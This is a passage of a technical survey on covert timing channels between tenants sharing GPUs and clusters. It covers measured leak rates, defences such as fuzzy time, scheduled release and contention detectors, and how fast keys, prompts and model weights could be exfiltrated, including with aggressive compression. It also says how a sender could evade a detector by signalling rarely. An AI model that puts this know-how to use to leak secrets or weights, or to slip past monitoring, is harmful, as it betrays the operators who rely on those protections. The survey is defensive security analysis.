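That rate is hard to reconcile with the timings. To reach a combined 3.95 megabytes a second, each of the four sets would have to deliver a bit every 127 nanoseconds, but the fastest remote read takes about 420 nanoseconds at 1.5 gigahertz. Unless the receiver overlapped its reads in a way the paper does not describe, the researchers may have meant 3.95 megabits a second. Each set would then have about a microsecond per bit, enough for one or two reads. Even at the lower rate, sending a 128-bit key would take only 32 microseconds.

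This experiment also shows an incomplete division, because one tenant could reserve memory on another tenant's GPU. Making only one GPU visible to each tenant should close this channel without disadvantaging tenants who need only one. The paper argues that MIG would not stop cross-GPU attacks, but the P100 predates MIG, so the researchers could not test this on the machine they attacked.

Hiding the other GPUs does not divide the links between them. *NVBleed* (2025) examined two generations of NVLink and found that programs can detect each other through delays on the link and through NVLink's traffic counters. It built two covert channels and demonstrated a side channel between virtual machines. A faster link may make the delays harder to produce, because a sender has to generate more traffic to fill it. *PAGE404* makes this point about the GH200's link between processor and GPU, which carries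 900 gigabytes a second. Extra bandwidth would not stop the leak through the counters, which does not depend on filling the link.

### The channel through host memory

GPUs with no NVLink can still communicate through the server's main memory, also called host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* describes a channel between two such GPUs. When a GPU accesses host memory, a unit called the IOMMU checks and translates the address. The IOMMU caches recent translations, but if a GPU uses many different pages, the IOMMU has to look up the rest in tables stored in host memory. These lookups compete with other traffic at the memory controller.

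The sender transmits a 1 by writing to many different pages of host memory and a 0 by pausing. The receiver, on the other GPU, times reads from its own buffer. How much those reads slow down depends more on how many pages the sender touches than on how much data it writes. Writing to a large region at 4 gigabytes a second slowed the receiver's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while rewriting a small region at the same rate had almost no effect.

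The researchers sent 512 random bits without an error at 20 bits a second. About 0.5% of the bits were wrong at 50 bits a second, and about 9% were wrong at 100. After correcting for errors, the channel carries 48 reliable bits a second at the 50-bit speed and 56 at the 100-bit speed, so doubling the speed gained little. The receiver limits the rate because it can take only about 340 measurements a second while the sender is active.

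The researchers also tested a standard language-model serving system that stores part of its working data in host memory. They could not detect its activity, probably because it writes in short bursts. This is reassuring for the owner of an honest service, but the tampered library could write to host memory continuously whenever it had data to send.

Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal on the one machine where researchers could try it, but operators should leave it on because it also stops devices from accessing memory that does not belong to them. Placing tenants on different memory controllers works better. On a server with two processors, each with its own controller, a sender on the same controller as the receiver slowed the receiver's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while a sender on the other controller changed them by 0.3 nanoseconds. This small difference does not prove that the channel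 has zero capacity, but it would make the channel far slower. However many GPUs it has, such a server can hold only two groups of tenants that distrust each other.

The table lists the measured rates. The corrected figures are approximate because the formula for the binary symmetric channel does not cover lost or inserted bits, which some researchers counted as errors.

| Division | Shared part | GPU | Measured rate | Errors | Corrected rate |
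|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slices between virtual GPUs | host link | RTX 6000 | 64 kbit/s | 0.9% | 59 kbit/s |
| MIG | migration counters | GH200 | 15.5 kbit/s | about 5% | 11 kbit/s |
| MIG | driver | GH200 | 8.1 kbit/s | 4% | 6.1 kbit/s, in the runs that worked |
| Whole GPUs with NVLink | L2 cache of one GPU | P100 | 3.95 Mbyte/s, perhaps Mbit/s | 1.3% | 28 Mbit/s, or 3.6 |
| Whole GPUs without NVLink | memory controller | RTX PRO (Blackwell) | 50 bit/s | 0.5% | 48 bit/s |

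The channel on an undivided H100 carries 44 megabits a second, several thousand times the best rate between MIG instances in the table. Division clearly helps, although the figures come from different machines and each is a lower bound. The slowest channel in the table still exceeds the 1 bit a second that the Orange Book considered acceptable in most settings.

### Giving each tenant whole servers

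If no server runs two tenants' work at once, none of these channels remains. A server's next tenant could still find traces of the previous one, but the operator has minutes between tenants to erase memory and restart the machine, compared with microseconds on a GPU that switches tenants many times a second.

The cost of giving each tenant whole servers depends on the size of the job. There is no extra cost for a tenant whose model already needs all eight GPUs in a server, but if a tenant needs only one, either the tenant or the operator has to pay for seven idle GPUs. Dividing a cluster by whole servers is therefore reasonable for large models but expensive for the small, intermittent jobs that led operators to share GPUs.

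Tenants on separate servers may still share network switches and storage. If the firewall lets the library's job use these, the library can cause delays there as it would on a chip. The tenants also share the software that assigns servers to jobs. Suppose the library can make its job request or release an extra server once a minute, and the second tenant can see how many servers are free. Without interference from other jobs, this sends one bit a minute, or a 128-bit key in just over two hours. An operator can close this channel by giving each tenant a fixed number of servers, but this is spatial partitioning again and has the same drawback of idle capacity.

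Dividing the hardware, however completely, does not affect what the job sends to its own clients. Instead of renting GPUs, the attacker can become a client of the language model service, and the library can then hide bits in the wording of an answer or in the time it takes to arrive. Lampson called this kind of path a legitimate channel, and the operator cannot remove it without shutting down the service.

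## Limiting the rate of the channels that remain

An operator who cannot separate two tenants completely can still try to slow the channels between them, which was Lampson's second answer. The operator can add noise, blur clocks, release results on a schedule or react to suspicious contention. For some of these methods, a calculation shows that no sender can exceed a given rate. Others have only slowed the attacks researchers tried, and a better attack might be faster.

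### How much noise it takes

Noise makes the receiver misread more bits. The capacity of a binary symmetric channel reaches zero only when half the bits are wrong, so the operator needs to know how close to half is close enough. Let the error probability be 1/2 − d, so that the receiver is right with probability 1/2 + d. Since log₂(1/2 ± d) = −1 + log₂(1 ± 2d), the capacity per slot becomes

C = (1/2 + d) log₂(1 + 2d) + (1/2 − d) log₂(1 − 2d).

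For small x, log₂(1 + x) is close to (x − x²/2)/ln 2. If we substitute 2d and −2d for x, the terms proportional to d cancel, and

C ≈ 2d²/ln 2 = 2.885 d² bits per slot.

Capacity falls with the square of the receiver's advantage, d, so reducing the advantage tenfold makes the channel a hundred times slower. But the 44-megabit channel on the H100 is so fast that the operator must remove almost all of the advantage. To cut 44 million slots a second to 1 bit a second, the operator needs 44,000,000 × 2.885 d² = 1, which gives d = 0.000089. The receiver would then read a slot correctly 50.009% of the time.

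Suppose the system tries to achieve this with random delays. The sender's activity adds 24 cycles to the receiver's read, which is realistic for an A100, and the system adds a delay that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. A receiver that guesses 1 whenever a read takes longer than the midpoint is right with probability of about 1/2 + 0.2 × 24/s. The standard deviation therefore has to be about 54,000 cycles, for a read that may otherwise take 39. Delays cannot be negative, so the average delay would also be tens of thousands of cycles. A GPU can cover waits of a few hundred cycles by running other threads, but it has far too few threads to cover waits this long.

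Such long delays would also leave time for far fewer slots, so somewhat less noise would be enough. Much of the protection would then come from slowing memory for everyone. The system must also apply the same random delay to all the reads in a slot. If it draws a new delay for each read, the receiver can make a hundred reads at once and average them, which reduces the noise tenfold.

The system could instead create contention by flooding the shared unit in randomly chosen slots. A slow read could then be due to either the sender or the system, while a fast read shows that both were quiet. When the system floods almost every slot, each remaining slot carries about 0.53 bits. To limit the channel to 1 bit a second, the system could therefore leave only about two of the 44 million slots each second unflooded. The unit would be fully loaded practically all the time, so honest programs would probably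 do as well with a fixed share each, which would reduce the channel's capacity to zero.

### Allowing contention part of the time

In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray proposed switching at random between ordinary contention and fixed shares. His example is a computer in which several processors reach a shared memory over one bus. The sender floods the bus with requests for a millisecond to send a 1 and makes none to send a 0. The receiver counts how many of its own requests the bus completes. Wei-Ming Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, had described this channel earlier and put its rate at more than 1,000 bits a second.

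In Gray's scheme, a central clock ticks every 10 milliseconds, and at each tick a random bit selects either an insecure or a secure mode until the next. The processors compete for the bus as usual in the insecure mode, but take fixed turns in the secure mode, like the time slots in the previous section. The system also delays other events that could serve as clocks until the next tick, so the receiver gets 100 readings a second. Gray assumes that each reading can take 100 distinguishable values.

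The capacity is 100 × log₂ 100 = 664 bits a second if the bus always stays in the insecure mode, and is otherwise almost exactly proportional to the fraction of time the bus spends in that mode. By choosing this fraction, the operator can limit the capacity to a calculable value, including zero, which is not possible by adding noise of unknown strength.

However, low limits recover very little performance. In Gray's model, a limit of 10 bits a second allows contention in about 1.5% of the intervals. At that limit, on a machine with four processors, a processor that needs the bus while the others are idle gets 26% of it on average, compared with 25% under fixed turns alone and 100% on an unprotected bus.

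On a GPU the tradeoff is even worse. Keeping the 44-megabit-per-second channel to an average of 1 bit a second would allow the tenants about 2 milliseconds of contention a day. The sender could transmit its daily allowance of 86,400 bits in those 2 milliseconds, so the average would be a poor measure of whether a 128-bit key is safe. Gray's scheme also works only on shared resources fitted with special hardware, which only the manufacturer could build into a GPU.

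### Blurring the clocks

Fuzzy time, which Hu presented in 1991, is a software remedy that covers every timing channel at once by making all the clocks available to a program noisy. He implemented it in the VAX security kernel, which ran virtual machines at different secrecy levels on one computer. The kernel's designers were aiming for the Orange Book's class A1.

The kernel holds back events that could serve as a clock, such as timer interrupts, arriving data and notices that a disk operation has finished. It delivers them together at the next tick of a clock whose intervals vary randomly around an average of 20 milliseconds. Programs that ask for the time of day get it only at these ticks, rounded to a tenth of a second.

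Fuzzy time slows the bus channel in two ways. First, the receiver gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. An attacker can try to make up for this by using more levels of traffic, but the number of bits per reading grows only logarithmically with the number of levels, so a hundred levels give at most 6.6 bits per reading. Second, each processor has its own random clock, so the sender does not know when the receiver's next reading will begin and has to hold each signal for longer to be sure the receiver gets it.

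Hu reported a rate below 10 bits a second with fuzzy time. Hu and his colleague John Wray told Gray that their team had obtained this figure by writing an attack and measuring its speed. The figure is therefore a lower bound on the capacity, although Hu had presented it as an upper limit. Gray tried to calculate the capacity and failed. Even if the sender can only switch its traffic on or off each millisecond, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns in a tenth of a second, and the calculation has to find the best probability for each.

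Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system with the same average interval and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second. His countermeasures include redesigning the scheduler, so the channel he modelled was probably not the bus channel. If so, both figures may be correct, but limiting the bus channel to 10 bits a second would not have limited the whole system to that rate.

The VAX kernel's developers reported that fuzzy time accounted for 5 to 6% of processor use in benchmarks that ran several programs together. Gray points out that this figure doesn't measure the effect on response times. A disk request waits for one tick on its way out and the reply waits for another, which must add at least 20 milliseconds on average. Fuzzy time also uses more than 1,400 random bits a second, so the designers had to accept a weaker random number generator. An attacker who can work out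 the intervals, even afterwards, can undo much of the protection.

### Why a GPU program can make its own clock

Fuzzy time became harder to apply on later computers. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham considered it in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (2011) for Xen, which runs several virtual machines on one server, but x86 processors provide a cycle counter, which made it difficult. NVIDIA's GPUs have such a counter on every SM, and a manufacturer could hide it or round its value.

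Hiding the counter would not be enough, because a GPU program can count in one warp while another waits for memory. The counting warp repeatedly adds 1 to a number in the SM's on-chip memory, and the other warp reads that number before and after its load. This is much harder on a single conventional processor, where a program usually cannot count while it waits for memory.

A receiver can also work without any number that resembles a time. For example, it can run one warp that does a fixed amount of arithmetic and another that makes a fixed number of loads, then record which finishes first. It chooses the amounts so that the loads normally finish slightly earlier. The sender can reverse this order by slowing the loads more than the arithmetic, so the order reveals the bit.

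The chip would have to add random delays to the relative progress of a program's own threads to blur these measurements. The noise calculation showed that these delays would need to be far larger than the delay the sender causes. They would also slow useful kernels, because threads that work on one calculation often have to wait for the slowest of them. Fuzzy time had little overhead on the VAX partly because it didn't interfere with the inner workings of each program.

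The receiver may be outside the GPU. *Leaky Buddies* (2020) describes covert channels between the CPU and GPU of an integrated system, and the faster of the two carries 400 kilobits a second with 0.8% errors. If the operator of such a system blurred only the GPU's clocks, a receiver on the CPU would still have an accurate clock.

### Releasing results on a schedule

Instead of blurring the clocks, a system can control when a job's results leave it. Suppose it releases results only every T seconds, and an outsider can distinguish k outcomes at each release. After n releases there are at most kⁿ different histories. They can convey at most n log₂ k bits, and they take nT seconds, so the rate cannot exceed

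log₂(k)/T bits a second.

This bound holds regardless of the attacker's skill or how the sender makes a result early or late. However, k must account for everything the outsider can use, such as whether a result appeared and how long it was. If the content can also carry hidden bits, k must account for every possible content, and the bound may become too high to be useful.

With k = 1, every release looks the same and the leak is zero, but the system must pad every result to the slowest possible time. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) describes a further drawback for data-analysis programs, which must either discard some of their input or reveal an upper limit on its size. The paper calls constant running times overkill for its purpose, because differential privacy only requires that similar datasets be indistinguishable. That weaker requirement would not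 protect an encryption key, since the receiver must not be able to tell any two keys apart.

How much a given T slows a job depends on the job. If a training job saves its weights every half hour and T is 1 second, waiting for each save adds at most 0.06% to its running time. If the outsider sees only whether a save has appeared, k is 2 and the limit is 1 bit a second. The operator could easily set T to a minute, which lowers the limit to 1 bit a minute, and the job may be able to continue training while the save waits.

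A chatbot can tolerate much less delay. Suppose it writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. With T = 1 second, the text arrives in bursts and the first words may be a second late. The tampered library can also vary the number of tokens ready at each release from 0 to 50, so k is 51 and the limit is 5.7 bits a second. Releasing text ten times a second would feel smoother, but each release would then have 0 to 5 tokens and the limit would rise to 26 bits a second. An attacker who holds a thousand conversations at once could receive a thousand times as much.

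None of this restrains the second tenant's kernel on a shared GPU. The kernel times its own reads, stores the results in its own memory, and does not depend on releases from the first tenant's job. Scheduling the second tenant's output does not help either, because the kernel can collect 44 million bits in the one second between releases and then send them together as 5.5 megabytes of ordinary data. To limit this channel, the hardware would have to schedule the replies to individual memory requests, which amounts to the fixed time slots described in the previous section.

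Schedules are more useful for deciding how to divide a cluster. Suppose two tenants share the seven slices of a GPU under MIG, and every ten minutes the operator moves slices to the busier tenant. If each tenant keeps at least one slice, there are six possible divisions, so these decisions can leak at most log₂(6)/600 = 0.0043 bits a second. The tenants recover some of the capacity that a permanent division would waste. Lampson describes a similar arrangement, in which a customer lets a service change its paging rate once a minute. The bound covers only the operator's decisions, and the slices still share the components that researchers have used to signal across MIG.

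### A pump for one-way traffic

Sometimes the tenant without secrets has to send data to the one that holds them, as when a storage service supplies data to a confined training job. The service needs acknowledgements so that it can resend lost messages, but the job can send information back by delaying its acknowledgements.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, placed a trusted buffer, the pump, between two sides called Low and High. Low sends a message to the pump, which stores and acknowledges it. High collects messages from the pump and acknowledges them separately. As long as the buffer has room, Low's acknowledgement takes a fixed time, whatever High does.

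A sender in High can defeat the plain buffer by letting it fill. Low's next message then has to wait until High removes an old one. If High waits either 1 or 2 milliseconds before removing one, this is the same timing channel as in the chess program described earlier. Allowing for longer delays as well, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst case at one bit per shortest possible acknowledgement time.

If each acknowledgement carries 1 bit, an operator could meet the Orange Book's limit by slowing the acknowledgements, but Low could then send only about one message a second. The pump instead adds random delays to the acknowledgements, based on High's average response time, which it can measure from the buffer. Kang and Moskowitz designed it so that Low's average wait does not change unless a Trojan horse is present, in which case the delays reduce the channel's capacity.

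The pump suits a cluster better than the inside of a GPU. In a cluster, it could sit between the storage service and the training job, where all traffic passes through one connection as separate messages. Two tenants on the same SM don't send each other messages, so there are no acknowledgements for a pump to delay.

### Bounding the total leak

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) shows how to limit what a program reveals through the timing of its outputs. The method wraps the program in a mitigator that delays each output. This class of mitigators can keep the leak within any given bound, but reduces performance. Using them requires no knowledge of how the program works.

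A simple mitigator, for example, predicts that a result will be ready every q seconds and releases one at each predicted time, holding back any that are early. The outsider knows these times in advance, so they carry no information. Only an empty slot, which the outsider sees when no result is ready in time, can carry information. After each empty slot, the mitigator doubles the interval for later releases.

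Doubling makes empty slots rare. By the time a job has caused n of them, at least

q + 2q + 4q + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹q = (2ⁿ − 1)q

seconds have passed. If q is 1 millisecond, a job can cause at most 26 in a day. The first can occur at any of 86.4 million times, so it carries up to 26.4 bits. Each later one has about half as many possible times as the one before, and so carries about one bit less. Adding these up gives a limit of about 360 bits for the whole day. Without the mitigator, the same job could send a bit every millisecond by producing or withholding a result, or 86.4 million bits a day.

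The limit grows very slowly, roughly as half the square of log₂(t/q) for a running time t, so a second day adds about 27 bits. However, the first day's limit of 360 bits is already larger than a 128-bit key. Starting with an interval of one minute, which would probably be acceptable for a training job, reduces that limit to about 61 bits.

An interactive service would have more trouble. Ten empty slots lengthen the interval from a millisecond to a second, and the mitigator cannot distinguish a deliberate pause from a lack of requests. In practice it would have to count only delays in answering requests that have already arrived, and return to shorter intervals from time to time, which would let more information out. The doubling also helps confinement because a library that signals by pausing slows down its own job, and the owner may notice.

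A mitigator around the first tenant's output, like a fixed release schedule, doesn't stop the second tenant's kernel from timing its own reads. A manufacturer could instead place mitigators between the shared memory system and each tenant. These would soon predict a response time close to the slowest for every read. GPUs tolerate long waits better than conventional processors do, so the delay might be bearable, but the design would need new hardware, and the two tenants would still compete for the memory's total bandwidth.

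### Reacting to contention

All of these methods slow the system even when nobody is using a covert channel, or at least when legitimate jobs behave irregularly. A reactive defence acts only after it detects an attack. *GPUGuard* (2019) combines a detector with a defence called Tangram, which removes the contention between two kernels while both keep running on the same SM. The detector is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests learned from examples.

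In the paper's tests, the detector caught every attack and raised a false alarm in 8.5% of harmless cases. The defence slowed programs by 8 to 23% when active and did not slow them otherwise. Even with it active, programs ran 69 to 96% faster than when the kernels had to take turns. If each false alarm slows only the case in which it occurs, the average slowdown for harmless programs is between 0.7 and 2%. The paper cites a GPU simulator and a circuit-design tool, so these figures probably come from a simulated chip.

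The 100% detection rate applies only to the attacks that the researchers tried. They published in 2019, before the network channel of 2021 and the lookup-unit channel of 2026, and a detector trained to recognise contention in one part of the chip may miss it in another. The sender could also adapt, for example by signalling in only one slot per second, which would make it look almost exactly like an ordinary program that occasionally has to wait.

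The response also has to be fast. If a detector needs a millisecond of measurements to decide, the H100 channel can send 44,000 bits before the defence begins. To stop a 128-bit key from leaking, the defence would have to respond within 3 microseconds, which is about the length of one slot on each SM.

The defence can also become a channel. A slowdown of 8 to 23% is large enough for a receiver to notice, so a sender can trigger the alarm to send a 1 and behave normally to send a 0. An operator can limit this by allowing the defence to switch on or off only at the start of each second. Its decisions then reveal at most 1 bit a second, by the formula for scheduled release, but an attack could run for up to a second before the defence stops it.

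Other defences cover only one resource. In *TLB-pilot*, Di, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed that kernels on one GPU can interfere through the cache for address translations, and reduced that interference through kernel scheduling. Some channels do not need this kind of contention. In *The First Concept and Real-world Deployment of a GPU-based Thermal Covert Channel*, González-Gómez, Cordero-Zuñiga and colleagues sent data between two programs through the GPU's temperature. A detector that looks for kernels competing over caches or arithmetic units is not designed to detect a program that only warms the chip.

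### Guarantees and measured reductions

The table compares what each limit rests on.

| Method | Support for the limit | What could exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays or traffic | calculation | a sender that causes longer delays than the designer assumed, or a receiver that predicts the noise |
| Random switching to fixed turns | calculation | any shared resource without the mechanism |
| Fuzzy time | one attack below 10 bits a second; a model that predicts about 50 | clocks that a program makes for itself |
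| Scheduled release | count of possible outcomes | hidden data in the results; timing inside the GPU |
| Pump | calculation for the acknowledgements | any other path between the two sides |
| Predictive mitigation | count of possible outcomes | hidden data in the results; timing inside the GPU |
| GPUGuard | attacks that the researchers tried | slower attacks, and channels the detector has not learned |

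A calculated limit can fail if its assumptions are wrong, but an engineer can check those assumptions one at a time. The operator has nothing comparable to check when the only evidence for a defence is a measured reduction. Measured reductions also tend to sound better than they are because the original rates are so high. A defence that cuts the H100 channel's rate by 99.99% leaves 4,400 bits a second.

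Gray suggested using both kinds together. Fuzzy time would slow every timing channel by an uncertain amount, and his own method would put a firm limit on the fastest one. A GPU operator could similarly run a detector on top of MIG and scheduled changes to the slices. The detector might catch some attacks through resources the slices still share, but the operator still could not promise a lower rate.

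Any such promise must also cover parallel use, which *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) lists as a particular risk of the cloud. With a limit of 1 bit a second for each SM, a job that shares a hundred H100s with the attacker could leak 13,200 bits a second. To limit that job to 1 bit a second in total, the operator would have to limit each SM to one bit every 3 hours and 40 minutes.

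## What a given leak rate exposes: keys, prompts and model weights

Whether a limit of 1 bit per second is strict enough depends on what secrets the job handles. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in about four minutes, but the weights of a very large model would take a quarter of a million years. An operator setting a limit or deciding which jobs may share hardware therefore has to start from the size of each secret.

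### The time a secret takes to leak

Suppose a secret has S bits, and the sender and receiver have n channels that each carry R reliable bits a second. The time to leak the secret is

T = S / (n × R).

The formula assumes that the channels do not interfere with each other and that the sender sends a different part of the secret over each one.

The table gives the times for a single channel. The prompt has 4,000 characters (about 700 words of English) at 8 bits each, or 32,000 bits. The model has a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so its weights take up 8 × 10¹² bits (1 terabyte). The two slower rates are the Orange Book's thresholds for acceptable and high capacity. The two faster rates are close to what researchers have measured between MIG instances and on an undivided H100.

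| Rate | 256-bit key | Prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 8 hours 53 minutes | 253,000 years |
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 bits a second | 0.03 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 25 years |
| 40 million bits a second | 6.4 microseconds | 0.8 milliseconds | 2.3 days |

The weights are 31 billion times as large as the key. At 10,000 bits a second, the weights would be obsolete long before they had all leaked, but the whole key would leak before any person or monitoring program could react. Dividing a GPU with MIG therefore helps a great deal to protect the weights but hardly helps to protect the key.

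The formula also gives the maximum leak rate for a required lifetime, as in Gligor's calculation for session keys. For a secret to last a year, the total rate must stay below S divided by the number of seconds in a year. That limit is 253,000 bits a second for the weights, one bit every 16 minutes for the prompt and one bit every 34 hours for the key.

Since the measured rates are lower bounds, a better attack would shorten all the times in the bottom two rows. A sender that can read a secret can also choose to send only part of it. If a prompt contains a 16-digit card number, the number is 53 bits, which takes less than a minute to send at 1 bit a second.

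### How the protection of weights weakens

The 25-year figure is for a single channel. A thousand channels, each carrying 10,000 bits a second, would together carry 10 megabits a second and leak the weights in 9.3 days. A popular model may well run on a thousand GPUs, and the tampered library would be on all of them.

This example is less realistic than it looks, because a trillion-parameter model does not fit in a slice of a GPU. The weights alone need 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and most of the remaining memory in two eight-GPU servers would go to the model's working data. An operator has little room for a second tenant on those GPUs and little reason to seek one. Channels between such a model and its neighbours are more likely to run between whole GPUs. A thousand channels like the one through host memory, at 48 bits a second each, would take more than five years to leak the weights.

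Smaller models are more exposed, because their weights take less time to leak and they are the models operators are most likely to put on shared GPUs. A model with 40 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up half of an H100's memory, so an operator might well give the other half to someone else. At 40 megabits a second, the model's weights would leak in 2 hours and 13 minutes.

A thief can also compress the weights before leaking them. Operators already store weights at lower precision to save memory, and going from 8 bits to 4 halves the time needed to leak them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses them much further. Ordinary compression must produce a model that still runs quickly and well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it afterwards. The method divides each layer's weights into small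 groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds the weights and trains the model a little more.

They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this a sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. After further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what the original developer had used, the compressed model scored 54.9% on a standard test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original.

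Their evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, on a test where guessing gives about 25%. They had repaired it with only a twentieth as much training data, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. They suggest that compression of more than a hundredfold may be possible, because they could reconstruct a 70-billion-parameter model's weights with little numerical error at 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not test whether that model still worked. An owner should probably plan for about 1 bit per parameter and treat 0.1 as possible but undemonstrated.

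Sometimes the valuable part of a model is small. Many companies take a model that anyone can download and train an adapter, a set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. An attacker can download the original model too, and so needs to leak only the adapter. In a common design, the adapter for a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights is two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in the original matrix. An adapter for four such matrices in each of 80 layers has 84 million numbers, which is 1.34 billion bits at 16 bits each.

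The amount of data the sender must leak falls most if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup or a stolen disk. The sender then needs to leak only the key.

| What the sender leaks | Size in bits | One channel of 10,000 bits a second | A thousand such channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter weights, 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² | 25 years | 9.3 days |
| The same at 4 bits | 4 × 10¹² | 12.7 years | 4.6 days |
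| The same at 1.15 bits | 1.15 × 10¹² | 3.6 years | 32 hours |
| The same at 0.1 bits, if it works | 10¹¹ | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| Adapter | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 37 hours | 2.2 minutes |
| Key to an encrypted copy | 256 | 0.03 seconds | one channel is enough |

A competitor may want the methods and design knowledge that make models better, rather than the weights. Some of these are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, warns that they can leak through low-bandwidth channels. Two pages describing a training method come to about 48,000 bits, which would take eight minutes to leak at 100 bits a second. If a training job's code contains the method, the tampered library can read it.

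### What the attacker still has to do

All these times assume that the sender can already read the secret. To read weights, the sender must run code on the machines that use them, since weights kept elsewhere are usually encrypted. Brown and colleagues make the same assumption. An attacker with this access has already passed most of the owner's defences and needs a covert channel only if the firewall blocks every simpler route.

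An attacker could plausibly get in through a tampered library. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, cites a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a library that much AI software uses, as an example of an attack through a software supplier. The attackers got in through a malicious package called torchtriton, on which PyTorch depended. Owners can make this harder by running only code that they have reviewed and signed, but a reviewer has to recognise the sender, and code that reads its own array in a particular rhythm does not look much like theft.

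The receiver also has to send the data out of the cluster. If its outbound connection carries E bits a second, the leak rate cannot exceed the smaller of n × R and E. An ordinary connection on a rented machine is seldom the limit, because sending a terabyte over 9.3 days takes only a steady 10 megabits a second, and many honest customers send more. Rent is a larger obstacle. A thousand GPU shares for 9.3 days come to about 222,000 share-hours. At an assumed dollar per share-hour, the attacker would pay $222,000, which might deter a small criminal group but not a government.

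The longer a theft takes, the more likely the owner is to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. At their value of p, 0.1%, a theft that takes 25 years has about a 0.01% chance of success, and one that takes 9.3 days has a 99% chance. Even if p were 10%, the 9.3-day theft would succeed 38% of the time. No realistic value of p affects the theft of a key, which takes a fraction of a second.

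They chose 0.1% as a rough guess and acknowledge that in their model, a busier attacker is no more likely to be caught. For a covert channel on a GPU, p could be lower, because these channels are hard to audit. If the sender signals only 1% of the time to avoid slowing the service, leaking the weights at the H100's rate takes 231 days instead of 2.3, but leaking the key still takes only 0.64 milliseconds.

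Compressing the weights may also expose the thief, because finding good patterns for a trillion parameters takes a lot of computation on the owner's own machines. But Brown and colleagues think an attacker could stay below detection thresholds by processing the weights in small pieces.

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Extra training made one model 3 to 10% harder to compress, a small gain against an attacker who can compress tenfold. Another defence, which Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same. Pieces that leak in different weeks then no longer fit together, which would hinder a slow covert channel more than a fast one. Brown and colleagues found that the attacker can undo much of this with standard linear algebra. They easily recovered a single layer by placing it in a smaller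 working model, but relearning a whole model was much harder. They consider hidden watermarks the most promising option, although a watermark can show when and where a theft took place only after the thief has the model.

### Limits on outbound traffic

By limiting how much data leaves the building, an owner can try to ensure that large weights always take a long time to leak. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit works even against covert channels that nobody has discovered, which is true of few other defences.

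Most guidance on protecting weights is based on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in May 2025 that it had a "preliminary implementation" of limits on outbound bandwidth. It combined them with two-party control, under which a second person must approve access to the weights. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes the limits as a way to prevent theft of the entire weights. Anthropic's security standard at the time covered criminal groups and corporate spies, but excluded state programs that target the company specifically, for instance with new kinds of attack. It would probably not have covered a government that planted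 a library to signal across a GPU.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that the most sensitive weights be kept in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines with no connection to outside networks. Only software that the organisation has tested and signed may run there, and experiments that do not need direct access to the weights run elsewhere. Hardware at the boundary enforces a fixed limit on outgoing data, so the limit holds even if an attacker has taken over the software inside. Like the Common Criteria, the draft leaves the figure to each organisation, which sets it according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

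Suppose the owner of the trillion-parameter model wants theft of the weights to take at least a year, and so limits outgoing data to 253,000 bits a second. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second, at about four characters each, sends 1,600 bits a second per conversation, so the limit allows 158 conversations at once. That may be enough for a research group, but a public service needs thousands of times that capacity.

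Thiergart and colleagues' limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where this is not the case. They suggest sending out less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. Text also compresses well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that a weaker model outside the boundary write the full text for the user, while the most capable model sends out only very short answers to the weaker model's questions.

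But an owner who counts on compression should expect the thief to use it too. If the service compresses its text to a quarter of its size, the original limit allows 632 conversations. If the thief can compress the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, the owner has to lower the limit to 36,000 bits a second for the theft to still take a year, which allows only 91 conversations.

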